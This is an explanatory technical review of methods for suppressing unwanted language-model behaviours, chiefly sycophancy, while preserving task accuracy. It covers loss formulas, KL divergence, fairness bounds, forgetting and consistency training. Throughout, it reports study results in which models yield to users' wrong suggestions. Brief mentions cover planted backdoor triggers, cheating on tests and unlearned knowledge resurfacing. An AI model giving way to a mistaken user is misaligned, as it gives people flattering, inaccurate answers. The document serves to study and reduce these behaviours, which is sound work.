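# Trade-offs between suppressing targeted model behaviours and preserving task accuracy

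## What it means to suppress a behaviour and keep accuracy

Suppressing a behaviour in a machine-learning model means changing the model so that it stops giving one kind of response, the target behaviour, without getting worse at its other work. Developers do this to stop models from agreeing with users who are wrong, reciting copyrighted text, reacting to hidden triggers or cheating on tests. Performance on the other work is usually measured by task accuracy, the share of correct results on the tasks the developer wants the model to keep doing well. The target behaviour is often easy to reduce, and most of the difficulty lies in doing so without losing correct answers on those tasks.

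Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia, with Sydney and Canberra among the options, and the model answers Canberra. Another user asks the same question but first writes "I think the answer is Sydney", and the model answers Sydney. Researchers call this sycophancy, and current models still do it. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave models questions together with a user's suggestion that contradicted the model's own answer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the suggestion 78% of the time and Claude Opus 5 did so 21% of the time. Half of the suggestions were correct, though, so these rates include useful corrections as well as failures.

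A language model is a neural network, a very large function with adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine how probable it makes each possible continuation of a text. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes while processing an input. They vary with the input, whereas the weights stay fixed once training ends. A loss is a single number for how bad the model's output is on some examples. One common loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. If the right answer is Canberra, the loss is about 0.11 when the model gives it a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 when the model gives it 0.1. The gradient of the loss measures, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Training repeatedly moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Fine-tuning is further training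 of a model that already works, usually on a smaller and more specific set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a response, a scoring procedure gives it a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely, all without needing right answers to copy.

### The general objective

Most training methods for suppression fit one formula:

total loss = task loss + λ × suppression loss

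In the Canberra case, the task loss is the negative log probability of the correct answer, averaged over plain questions. A simple version of the suppression loss is the average probability that the model gives to the suggested answer on questions that include a wrong suggestion. The developer picks the suppression strength λ, which sets how much extra task loss to accept for a given fall in the suppression loss.

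Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, used the formula in close to its simplest form. Their small network compressed sixteen numbers into four and reconstructed all sixteen. The task loss was the average squared error of the reconstruction. The suppression loss was the square of one chosen output, so training pushed that output towards zero while the task loss kept the other fifteen close to their inputs.

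In larger projects the second term is often harder to see. A developer may fine-tune a model on a mixture of plain questions and questions with wrong suggestions, all paired with the correct answer. The code has no λ, but the share of questions with suggestions has roughly the same effect. Another developer may leave the weights unchanged and add something to the activations at run time, with the size of the addition serving as λ.

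The formula also resembles ordinary regularisation, which adds a weighted penalty to the task loss. Weight decay, for example, penalises the sum of the squared weights, which can be computed without running the model on any input. The penalty discourages large weights (and so, loosely, complicated functions), whatever those functions do. Early stopping, another method that Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* lists under regularisation, ends training when the loss on a separate validation set starts to rise. Neither method refers to users or suggestions. A suppression term, by contrast, requires somebody to first define the behaviour and collect inputs that bring it out.

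### KL divergence

Many projects add a penalty on drift as well, meaning any change in the model's outputs, good or bad. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which expresses how far one probability distribution lies from another. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes x,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln[P(x) / Q(x)]

Suppose the original model gives Canberra a probability of 0.9 and Sydney 0.1, and the fine-tuned model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. With the fine-tuned model as P and the original as Q, the divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1), which is −0.24 + 0.55, or 0.31. Swapping the two models gives 0.23, because the divergence depends on their order. It is zero for identical distributions and never negative. If both models pick their likelier option, they still answer Canberra, so task accuracy on this question is unchanged even though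 the probability of Canberra has fallen from 0.9 to 0.6.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the standard use of KL divergence in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward comes from a model of people's preferences. Training maximises the expected reward minus a constant times KL(new model‖original model). This drift penalty keeps the new model close to the original in every respect, including any sycophancy the original already had. Developers who combine it with a suppression term therefore do better to compute it on inputs where the model's behaviour should not change.

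### Four sets of inputs

That presupposes knowing which inputs those are. Any suppression project needs four sets of inputs, and for the opening case they might look like this:

| Set | Example | Wanted response |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers | "I think the answer is Sydney", before a question that the model gets right when asked plainly | Canberra |
| Close neighbours | The user suggests Canberra; or the model has said Sydney and the user pastes in an encyclopedia entry on Canberra | Agreement in the one case, a corrected answer in the other |
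| Ordinary task inputs | The plain question, and plain questions on other subjects | The same accuracy as before |
| Held-out versions of all three | New questions, new wordings, new sources ("my teacher says Sydney") | As above, without any training on these inputs |

The trigger set requires checking that the model knows the answer without the suggestion. If it would have said Sydney anyway, the suggestion didn't cause the error. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) counts a question only if the model answers it correctly both before and after the options are swapped. It defines the sycophancy rate as the share of those questions on which at least one wrong opinion flips the answer.

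Close neighbours are easy to leave out, and earlier work did so, according to two recent papers. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) paired triggers, where the model first answers correctly and then meets pushback without new information, with neighbours, where it first answers wrongly and then receives real evidence. For example, a model credits a violin concerto to Tchaikovsky and then reads a note about Max Bruch's. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) used a simpler neighbour, a user who is right. An intervention that cut sycophantic agreement by 89% also cut agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%.

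Researchers draw the line between triggers and neighbours in different places. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, challenged models with a bare "Are you sure?" and counted every correction of a wrong answer as worth keeping. Shapira and colleagues hold that only the support available at the time can justify a change of answer, whether or not the new answer is right. Their standard makes some common test items hard to classify. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls changes from right to wrong regressive sycophancy and changes from wrong to right progressive sycophancy, and some of its prompts back the suggested answer with a convincing but invented citation. A model that cannot look up the citation has much the same reason to change its answer in either direction, so it is unclear whether the regressive items belong among the triggers. The standard of Shapira and colleagues seems better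 for choosing what to train on, since a deployed model has no answer key. Lee's count is more useful for measuring whether users end up with more correct answers.

Held-out inputs should differ from the training inputs in more than the question. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained on questions from three collections and tested on a fourth, MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions across many subjects. This tests whether the training carries over to new questions, but not whether it carries over to suggestions made at a different point in the conversation, which can matter a great deal. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, put the sentence "I think the answer is X", with X a wrong option, before questions their models could answer. Models that had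 been through assistant training followed the suggestion on 12 to 52% of these questions, and on 61 to 100% when the same sentence came after they had already answered.

### The trade-off curve

Using these sets, a developer can plot each version of a model as a point, with the frequency of the target behaviour on the horizontal axis and task accuracy on the vertical axis. The trade-off curve shows the best attainable task accuracy at each frequency of the target behaviour. Where the curve is flat, the developer can suppress the behaviour further without losing accuracy. Where it falls steeply towards the left, each further reduction in the behaviour lowers accuracy sharply, and the developer needs a capability budget ε, the largest loss of task accuracy they decide in advance to accept, to know where to stop.

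An experimental result is a single point that can lie well below the curve. Irpan and colleagues tested Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, which picked the user's wrong suggestion on 51% of questions and scored 61.0% on plain MMLU. Fine-tuning on answers from an older OpenAI model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, reduced the sycophancy to 38% but also lowered accuracy to 52.8%. Fine-tuning on Gemma's own answers to the plain questions also reduced sycophancy to 38%, with accuracy at 61.6%. The loss of about eight percentage points therefore came from the choice of training data and was not necessary for that much suppression. Any accuracy loss in a published result depends on the method used, and a better method may change it.

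Task accuracy on the vertical axis can also hide collateral damage, the unintended loss of behaviour or ability. Lee added a steering vector, a fixed direction in the activations, to the open model Qwen3-4B at run time. The rate at which the model abandoned correct answers fell from 6.1% to zero, and overall accuracy did not change, but the rate at which it corrected wrong answers fell from 13.8% to 1.5%. This loss was visible only in measurements of neighbouring behaviours.

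### Rarer behaviour, insensitivity to a cue, and removal

A developer who wants to suppress a behaviour may want the model to show it less often, to stop responding to whatever triggers it, or to no longer contain the knowledge behind it. Evidence that a model meets one of these goals is often poor evidence that it meets another.

The most modest aim is to make the behaviour rarer, which can be tested by counting wrong switches. But the count can fall for reasons that have little to do with the suggestion. Yao and colleagues separate the model's lead, the log probability of its own answer minus that of the suggested one, from the push, the amount by which the suggestion shrinks that lead. Suppose one model gives Canberra a probability of 0.90 and Sydney 0.09, a lead of 2.3, and a second gives them 0.60 and 0.30, a lead of 0.7. A suggestion with a push of 1.5 leaves the first model on Canberra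 but flips the second to Sydney, although it moved both by the same amount. In the models they tested, training after the base stage made the typical lead over the runner-up answer two to twenty times larger. When the suggestion came before the question, the later models flipped less than their base versions, although the push was no smaller. Larger leads also make wrong answers harder to correct.

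Insensitivity to a cue is a stricter aim. The model's answers should be the same with and without the cue, and the KL divergence between the two sets of answer probabilities is a natural measure of the difference. Irpan and colleagues train for this directly by recording the model's response to a clean question, then training it to give the same response when the prompt also contains something like "I like answer A, but what do you think?" The method doesn't need correct answers, and it would preserve wrong answers as readily as right ones. They also caution that a model trained this way might learn to ignore too much. That hardly matters when the cue is a meaningless trigger phrase, but a user's remark sometimes contains a reason worth considering, so a model that ignored all such remarks would also be flawed.

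Removal means eliminating the influence of training examples chosen by the developer, called the forget set. The remaining training data form the retain set. By the standard test, removal succeeds if the changed model is approximately indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for removal in this sense. A model that refuses to discuss a text, or has become unlikely to reproduce it, may still fall well short of this standard. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, classifies most gradient-based unlearning methods as behavioural suppression, which may leave the knowledge in the weights.

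In the toy network of Samanta and colleagues, the chosen output was almost silent after suppression and detected its feature no better than chance. The compressing half of the network had stayed frozen throughout. When the researchers reset a single number in the other half, the output's bias, to its earlier value, the detection score rose from 0.505 to 0.815, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Language models can show something similar in ordinary conversation. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Pan and Wang, 2026) found that supposedly forgotten answers often return once a user asks the model to reconsider.

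Removal suits the Canberra question poorly, because there is no reason to make the model forget Sydney. The closest thing to a sensible forget set would be the training conversations in which an assistant gave way to a mistaken user. Even deleting those perfectly might not stop the behaviour, because Yao and colleagues found that every base model they tested already shifted towards a claim in its prompt, before any training as an assistant.

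## Why suppression can cost accuracy

Suppressing a behaviour can lower task accuracy for three reasons. First, the cue that triggers the behaviour may carry information about the right answer. Second, the behaviour may depend on the same parts of the network as another behaviour that the developer wants to keep. Third, training may change the model more than the suppression requires. The cause matters because no method can recover accuracy that came from information it has to discard, whereas a different training set may eliminate a loss caused by excessive change.

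### The cue carries information

Suppose every question has two options, and a user suggests one of them before the model answers. Option 1 is correct on 70% of the questions where the user suggests it and on 40% of those where the user suggests option 2; these percentages are the base rates. A developer who wants the model's answers to be unrelated to the suggestion might require it to choose option 1 equally often in both groups of questions. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves that when the base rates differ, any model that meets this requirement must make errors, even if it could otherwise answer every question correctly. The paper concerns decisions about people, where the groups might be men and women and the requirement is called demographic parity.

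The proof is short. Let q be the share of questions on which the model chooses option 1, which the requirement makes the same in both groups. In the first group, option 1 is correct on 0.7 of the questions. A model without errors there would have q = 0.7, and each error shifts the share by at most one question, so the error rate is at least the distance between 0.7 and q. In the second group it is at least the distance between 0.4 and q. Wherever q lies, the two distances add up to 0.3 or more:

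error rate in group 1 + error rate in group 2 ≥ |0.7 − q| + |q − 0.4| ≥ 0.3

In general, the two groups' error rates sum to at least the difference in their base rates. That difference is 0.3 here, so at least one group must have an error rate of 15% or higher. Setting q to 0.7 can eliminate errors in the first group, but the second group then has errors on at least 30% of its questions. Overall accuracy may not reveal this. If only a tenth of all questions belong to the second group, the overall error rate could be as low as 3%.

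The bound loosens when the developer accepts approximate independence. Zhao and Gordon show that the minimum sum of the two groups' errors falls by the gap between their rates of choosing option 1. With a tolerated gap of 0.1, the errors must sum to at least 0.2, and with a gap of 0.3 the bound disappears. It also disappears when the base rates are equal. For instance, a meaningless trigger phrase that appears at random has no bearing on the right answer, so this bound doesn't require a model to lose accuracy by ignoring it.

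Zhao and Gordon also trained networks on records from the 1994 US census to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year, which was true of 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women. To suppress the influence of gender, they added an adversary, a second network that tries to guess gender from the first network's activations. They trained the first network to make those guesses less accurate. The weight on the adversary plays the role of λ.

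| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Sum of the two groups' error rates | Gap in positive predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7% | 27.5% | 18.9 points |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 27.8% | 19.0 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6% | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5% | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0% | 2.8 points |

A weight of 5 removed most of the gap and raised overall error by 0.9 points. Increasing the weight to 50 added another 3.5 points of error and barely narrowed the gap further. The theorem explains neither increase, since the errors already summed to 27.5% without suppression, above the 19.7-point difference in base rates. These results are compatible with the bound but hardly test it, and the accuracy lost at the higher weight seems mostly unnecessary for parity.

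A lower bound at one point doesn't give the shape of the whole trade-off. Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, therefore considered every possible representation, meaning any set of numbers that a system computes from its input and then uses to answer. They measured how many bits of information each representation holds about the right answer and how many about the cue. If the input fully determines both, the most that a representation can hold about the answer while holding nothing about the cue is

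H(answer) − Δ × H(cue)

where Δ is the difference in base rates and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals one bit for a fair coin. If the two suggestions in the example are equally common, this comes to 0.99 − 0.3 × 1, or 0.69 bits. At the other extreme, a representation that keeps all 0.99 bits about the answer has to carry some information about the cue, because the answer itself is a clue to what the user suggested. But it needs to carry only 0.07 bits. Removing that small remainder costs 0.3 bits about the answer.

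Everything on the straight line between these two extremes is attainable as well. A system can use one representation on a random half of its inputs and another on the rest, and its averages then fall halfway between the two. Better combinations may exist beyond the line. When the answer is a number instead of a category, and the input features follow a normal distribution, Zhao and colleagues can calculate the exact curve. Take a cue whose correlation with the answer is 0.5. Their formula gives these values:

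| Share of the cue's variance still predictable | Largest share of the answer's variance still predictable |
|---|---|
| 25% | 100% |
| 5% | 91% |
| 0% | 75% |

Going from 25% to 5% lowers accuracy by nine points, and going from 5% to zero lowers it by another sixteen. A developer who can accept only a small loss of capability would do well to consider whether complete independence is necessary.

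All four methods that Zhao and colleagues tried on the census data fell short of the line. They retained 0.17 to 0.22 bits about income, when in theory they could have retained 0.63 bits with no information about gender. Part of that gap arises because the calculation assumes that the census entries determine a person's income, whereas even the unconstrained network in the table above was wrong about 15.7% of people. In *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning*, Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti (2021) extended the analysis to mixtures of categories and continuous quantities. They again found a necessary cost only where the target and the unwanted attribute are statistically dependent. They also caution that an adversary may miss some forms of dependence, so defeating it does not guarantee independence.

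These results all concern statistical independence across a population of inputs, which most suppression projects do not aim for. Consistency training, for example, trains a model to give the same answer to a question with and without the cue. A model that answers every question correctly does this. It would still choose option 1 on 70% of the questions in one group and 40% in the other, because option 1 is correct that often in each group, so Zhao and Gordon's bound does not apply to it.

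Ignoring the cue lowers accuracy when the model is unsure. For example, a model with no knowledge of the subject might have an error rate of 0.3 when it follows a suggestion of option 1 and 0.4 when it follows a suggestion of option 2. If it has to give the same answer regardless of the suggestion, its best choice is option 1, and its error rate in the second case rises to 0.6. The loss depends on how much the cue adds to what the model can already work out from the rest of the input, which can be a lot. In the tests by Shapira and colleagues, a model that ignored every suggestion would have kept a wrong answer at least half the time. A developer can estimate this loss before training by checking how often real users are right on the questions that the model gets wrong.

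### Wanted and unwanted behaviour share machinery

A model could in principle hold firm against a bare "Are you sure?" and still change its answer after reading a good source, because the two messages are different inputs. Ma and colleagues found that training often fails to teach models to treat them differently.

In Ma and colleagues' two-turn test, the model answers a question and then receives either pressure ("I think the answer is [wrong answer]. Are you sure?") or a reference note as evidence. Unsupported yielding is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong under pressure, and rational updating is the share of initially wrong answers that become correct after the evidence. Because the two rates come from different questions, a model could in principle score 0% on yielding and 100% on updating. Ma and colleagues also repeated the evidence test with the same note presented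 as the user's own opinion.

The tests used four small open models and four question sets: TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), PopQA (facts about obscure subjects), EX-FEVER (claims to judge true or false) and AQuA (mathematical word problems). Before any intervention, average yielding was 70.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, 73.6% for Llama-3.2-3B, 49.9% for Gemma-3-4B and 17.1% for Qwen3-8B. Average updating was between 54% and 64%, and it fell by 7 to 15 points when the note was presented as the user's opinion.

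The main training method was direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Anti-pressure pairs favoured keeping a correct answer under pressure, updating pairs favoured correcting a wrong answer after evidence, and joint training used both. The table below shows the changes for Llama-3.1 on held-out questions, in percentage points. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for the plain reference note and the second is for the note presented as the user's opinion.

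| Questions | Yielding after anti-pressure training | Updating after anti-pressure training | Yielding after joint training | Updating after joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −26.6 | +0.1 / −3.0 | −20.8 | +11.9 / +11.9 |
| PopQA | −41.9 | +9.6 / +11.3 | −46.9 | +13.5 / +20.1 |
| EX-FEVER | −32.9 | −53.7 / −48.9 | −26.4 | +0.9 / +9.7 |
| AQuA | −25.9 | −18.3 / −53.2 | +11.1 | +7.3 / −0.2 |

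On EX-FEVER, anti-pressure training made the model much less likely to yield to pressure, but also much less likely to accept corrections. Training Llama-3.1 only to update its answers when corrected raised updating on AQuA by 15.0 points, but it also raised yielding to pressure by 11.7 points. On PopQA, however, anti-pressure training improved both resistance to pressure and acceptance of corrections, so the two goals do not always conflict, even within one model.

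Joint training fully reversed the loss on EX-FEVER and kept most of the reduction in yielding. In ten of the sixteen combinations of model and question set, it lowered yielding and raised at least one measure of updating. Seven of the sixteen still showed a trade-off, which the paper defines as any case where one measure improves and another worsens, even by a fraction of a point. Qwen3 did worst. It rarely yielded to begin with, and anti-pressure training made it yield more often on all four question sets.

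To find out why the behaviours move together, Ma and colleagues looked at individual neurons and at attention heads, the units that carry information between positions in a text. They estimated how much each one's change in activation after the follow-up message shifted the model's preference between the right and the wrong answer. The 50 most influential neurons under pressure and the 50 most influential under evidence overlapped by 38 to 90%, depending on the model and the questions. Two random selections would overlap by less than 0.03%. The average activation shifts from pressure and evidence also pointed in similar directions, with cosines between 0.40 and 0.84 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions).

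This overlap may be partly an artefact. Both measurements compare a conversation that has a follow-up message with one that has none, so any neuron that responds simply to the presence of a second message could appear on both lists. A neutral follow-up, such as a request to repeat the answer, would have been a better baseline. The paper does show that the components matter for each behaviour separately. On PopQA, copying the activations of the top 5,000 components from a conversation with a follow-up into one without it reproduced 63 to 85% of the shift in preference. But as the paper notes, this test does not establish a shared mechanism.

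Comparing question sets gives some support to the shared-machinery explanation. In both Llama models, the top 5,000 neurons for the two behaviours overlapped by 64 to 71% on EX-FEVER and AQuA, where anti-pressure training cut updating from the plain note by 18 to 54 points. On TruthfulQA and PopQA, the overlap was 38 to 44% and updating from the plain note did not fall. Gemma doesn't fit this pattern. Its overlap was highest on AQuA, at 80%, yet its updating there rose slightly, though the training had barely reduced its yielding.

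If the two directions in the activations only partly overlap, it should be possible to separate them. Ma and colleagues subtracted from each direction the part that lies along the other (orthogonalisation) and steered with what was left. They called a setting selective if yielding did not rise and both measures of updating improved. Orthogonalisation increased the number of selective settings from 5 to 10 out of 36. The gains are small, and the test covered only the 120 held-out TruthfulQA questions. The best result for Llama-3.1, a 9.4-point fall in yielding, amounts to about five questions, and Gemma's best result came without orthogonalisation.

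Shared machinery no longer reduces accuracy when training or steering can change one behaviour without changing the other. At present, the more dependable way to achieve this is to include closely related behaviours in the training data, as joint training does. Even joint training failed in many of these cases, so a developer has to measure afterwards whether the model still updates.

### Training moves the model further than it needs to

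Llama-3.1 lost something else on EX-FEVER. After anti-pressure training it judged 7.1 percentage points fewer of the plain claims correctly, and after ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone, 14.0 points fewer. Plain claims come with neither pressure nor evidence, so a link between yielding and updating is a poor explanation for this. It looks more like catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities while learning something new. (Refusal training can lower reasoning accuracy, too.)

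*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) claims that how much a model forgets depends on how far training moves its outputs, and that developers can measure this shift on the new task alone. The measure is KL(original model‖new model), averaged over inputs from the new task. If true, this would be very convenient, because nobody can list all of a language model's old abilities, let alone test them.

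Shenfeld and colleagues trained many versions of the small language model Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions or tool use, some by supervised fine-tuning on fixed answers and others by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task and left scores on older benchmarks almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task only by lowering scores on the older benchmarks. A curve based on KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

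The second setting was a toy task, which allowed much tighter control. A small network learned to classify pictures of clothing and handwritten digits, then trained further on the digits only. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so for a picture of a 4 the network could answer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. The divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. Changes in the weights accounted for 34 to 58%, depending on the measure, and changes in the activations accounted for 52 to 55%.

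The digits also illustrate why training on a model's own outputs should change the model less. Suppose that for a picture of a 4, the original network gives "4" a probability of 0.5, "8" a probability of 0.2, and odd digits the remaining 0.3. Reinforcement learning samples from these probabilities and rewards even answers, so it tends to scale up the even answers the network already gives. The probabilities end near 0.71 for "4" and 0.29 for "8", and KL(new‖original) is 0.36. Supervised labels could instead be "8" for every even picture. These labels are equally correct, but to match them the network has to move all its probability to "8", for a divergence of 1.61.

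Shenfeld and colleagues prove a general version of this. When answers are either right or wrong, and under some regularity conditions, reinforcement learning converges to the always-correct model closest to the original. The proof measures closeness by KL(new‖original), as in the example, but the best predictor of forgetting was KL(original‖new). This makes little difference in the toy task, where KL(new‖original) still accounted for 93% of the variation in forgetting.

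Reinforcement learning also differs from supervised fine-tuning in other ways, such as making wrong answers less likely as well as making right ones more likely. On the science questions, a version that learned only from the model's own correct answers retained old abilities about as well as the full method. A method that used wrong answers, but took all its examples from sources other than the model, caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. In the toy task, where the researchers could calculate the closest perfectly accurate set of labels, supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. How much a model forgets apparently depends on which outputs it learns to produce, whatever the algorithm.

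Two later papers agree that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but cast doubt on KL divergence as the explanation. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on following instructions, general knowledge or an arithmetic game. The results of the two methods sometimes differed widely. On the game, supervised fine-tuning raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 25.5 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 36.4 points, while reinforcement learning raised it by 60.4 points with no loss on other tasks. Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning usually changed little, so the penalty does not explain why the models kept their old abilities. Like Shenfeld and colleagues, they attribute this to training on the model's own current outputs.

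But across the two smallest models, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, so divergence accounted for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. On general knowledge, for example, the smallest Llama model had a divergence of 39 after training on its own stored answers and 48 after training on a larger model's answers, yet forgetting was greater in the first case (34.6 points against 28.9). The correlation pools three tasks with very different divergences, which probably weakens it. Within each task, reinforcement learning always had both the smallest divergence and the least forgetting. KL divergence therefore seems good enough to distinguish a method that causes little forgetting from one that causes a lot, but not to rank two methods that both cause a lot.

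*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct conflict. The researchers trained the same Qwen model on science questions and looked for its circuit, the set of attention heads that the answers depend on. After reinforcement learning, the circuit still contained about 68% of the original heads, compared with 52% after supervised fine-tuning. The reinforcement-learned model also kept more of its older skills, although its outputs had diverged further from the original model's. On these results, a developer who picked the version with the smaller divergence would have picked the one that forgot more.

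This result is weaker than it first appears. Rojas Nunez and colleagues define divergence on the older tasks, while the claim in *RL's Razor* is about divergence on the new one, so both findings could be true. They also give no figures for the two divergences. They started reinforcement learning from the model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, so they compared one stage of training with two. The circuit comes from science questions, so keeping its heads is only indirect evidence about other skills. The paper is a good reason not to treat a small KL divergence as proof that nothing has been lost, but it doesn't refute the original claim. Shenfeld and colleagues say that they lack a mechanism and have not tested the largest models.

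None of these experiments tested suppression. The nearest case is Irpan and colleagues' experiment, in which training on an older model's answers reduced accuracy and training on the model's own answers did not. This fits the idea of unnecessary movement well. But a model's own answers may not always be enough, since the smallest Llama model in Chen and colleagues' work lost its 34.6 points after training on its own answers. Those answers were all generated before training began. When the researchers generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, two Qwen models reached comparable accuracy with mild forgetting or none.

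This kind of loss is the easiest of the three to avoid if the model already gives the wanted response some of the time. If it almost never does, its own outputs contain little to learn from. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning also caused forgetting when the target was far enough from the model's starting point. When the model shows a behaviour only sometimes, a developer can start with the model's own stored answers, test ordinary tasks early, and switch to fresh answers if accuracy starts to drop.

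## Training a model to ignore particular cues in its input

Many target behaviours are reactions to one part of the input, such as a user's guess, a coloured patch in the corner of a photograph, or a secret phrase that an attacker has planted. If developers can identify that part, they can train the model to respond as though it were absent. Input-gradient penalties discourage the model's output from depending on the cue. Consistency training teaches the model to respond the same way to an input with and without the cue.

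### Input-gradient penalties

Unlike the gradient used in training, which concerns the weights, an input gradient measures how the output changes with the input, for instance how much the probability of "seven" would shift if one pixel became slightly darker. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed marking the inputs that should not matter and penalising the gradient there:

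total loss = task loss + λ × Σₙ Σ_d (Aₙd × ∂/∂xₙd Σₖ log pₙₖ)²

Here n runs over the training examples, d over input values such as pixels, and k over the possible answers. The probability that the model gives to answer k is pₙₖ, and the mask A is 1 where the developer has marked an input as irrelevant and 0 elsewhere. (The original also includes weight decay.)

Suppose there are two answers, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and each unit of brightness in a marked pixel raises the log odds of the first answer, ln(0.9/0.1), by 2. The derivative of the summed log probabilities is 2 × (0.1 − 0.9) = −1.6, so the pixel adds (−1.6)²λ = 2.56λ to the loss. If training cuts the pixel's effect on the log odds from 2 to 0.5 and the probabilities stay the same, the pixel adds only 0.16λ.

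Ross and colleagues tested this on pictures of handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square revealed the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. Without the penalty, a network scored 99.6% in training and 55% in testing, compared with 96% in testing when the pictures had no squares. The penalty overcame the problem. The researchers usually set λ to 1,000, which made the two parts of the loss similar in size.

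A smaller experiment shows when such a penalty reduces accuracy. Two rules, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row, could each classify a set of tiny pictures perfectly. Networks always learned the corner rule until Ross and colleagues applied the penalty to the corners, after which the networks switched to the top row. This took about a thousand marked pictures, or only fifty when every training batch included marked ones. Over a wide range of intermediate settings, the network used a mixture of both rules. When the penalty covered both rules, accuracy fell to chance, because nothing else in the pictures indicated their class.

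A model can also lower the penalty by hardly responding to any input, which makes its gradients small everywhere. *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance* (2026) therefore divides the squared gradients on the irrelevant inputs by the total over all inputs, so that shrinking every gradient equally doesn't reduce the penalty. For models with many outputs, the same idea applies to the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) even penalises a Jacobian for being too small, to keep a robot's model of its surroundings responsive to the robot's own controls.

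More recent results are less encouraging than the original ones. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and added a coloured square, a telltale background or a tint over the whole image as a shortcut. In training, the shortcut matched the right answer in 50, 80 or 95% of the pictures. For each method, they trained networks over a grid of λ values and kept the λ that gave the highest accuracy on test pictures with random shortcuts. On average, methods that constrain the input gradients raised this accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points. Training on copies of the pictures that showed only the garment raised it by up to 4.8 points. Both figures are probably slightly too high, because λ was chosen using the same test set.

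The gradients improved much more than the accuracy did, with up to 14 points more of the measured importance falling on the garment. One likely reason is that a derivative describes only tiny changes. A network can be insensitive to a slightly redder square and still give a different answer when the square turns blue. The developer therefore has to test the cue by changing it.

Dembinsky and colleagues also found that accuracy often fell on test pictures where the shortcut still matched the answer, as expected when a network stops using an informative cue. Showing the network only the garment worked best when the shortcut was separate from the garment, as the square was. This helped less with the tint, which also covers the garment, and the gradient methods were more competitive in that case.

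### Matching the model's answers with and without the cue

Gradients suit pixels better than words, because words cannot change by small amounts. Language-model developers can instead write two versions of the input, one with the cue and one without. Irpan and colleagues call the version without the cue the clean prompt and the version with it the wrapped prompt. The clean prompt might be "What is 2+2? (A): 5, (B): 4", and the wrapped prompt might add "I like answer A, but what do you think?" before the same text.

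Bias-augmented consistency training, the output-level version described in the opening section, trains the model to repeat its recorded answer to the clean prompt when it sees the wrapped one. Irpan and colleagues made one pass through the data and gave the loss a weight of 1. They used no separate task loss, but the recorded answers partly serve the same purpose, because they train the model to keep giving the answers it gave without any attempt to influence it.

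The activation-level version compares activations while the model reads the prompt, before it has written anything. Its loss is

average over layers l and positions t of ‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖²

where h is the list of activations at that layer and position in the model under training, and h₀ is the corresponding list in the original model. The clean activations are fixed targets, so training can reduce the loss only by changing how the model processes the wrapped prompt.

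To test whether this could work, Irpan and colleagues first used activation patching, which copies activations at run time. They padded the two prompts to the same length and replaced the wrapped prompt's activations with the clean prompt's at every layer and position. Gemma 2 2B then avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49% without patching. Patching a single layer gave 65%. The 86% is close to a ceiling, because patching everywhere removes almost all trace of the suggestion, and some of the remaining 14% are questions the model gets wrong anyway.

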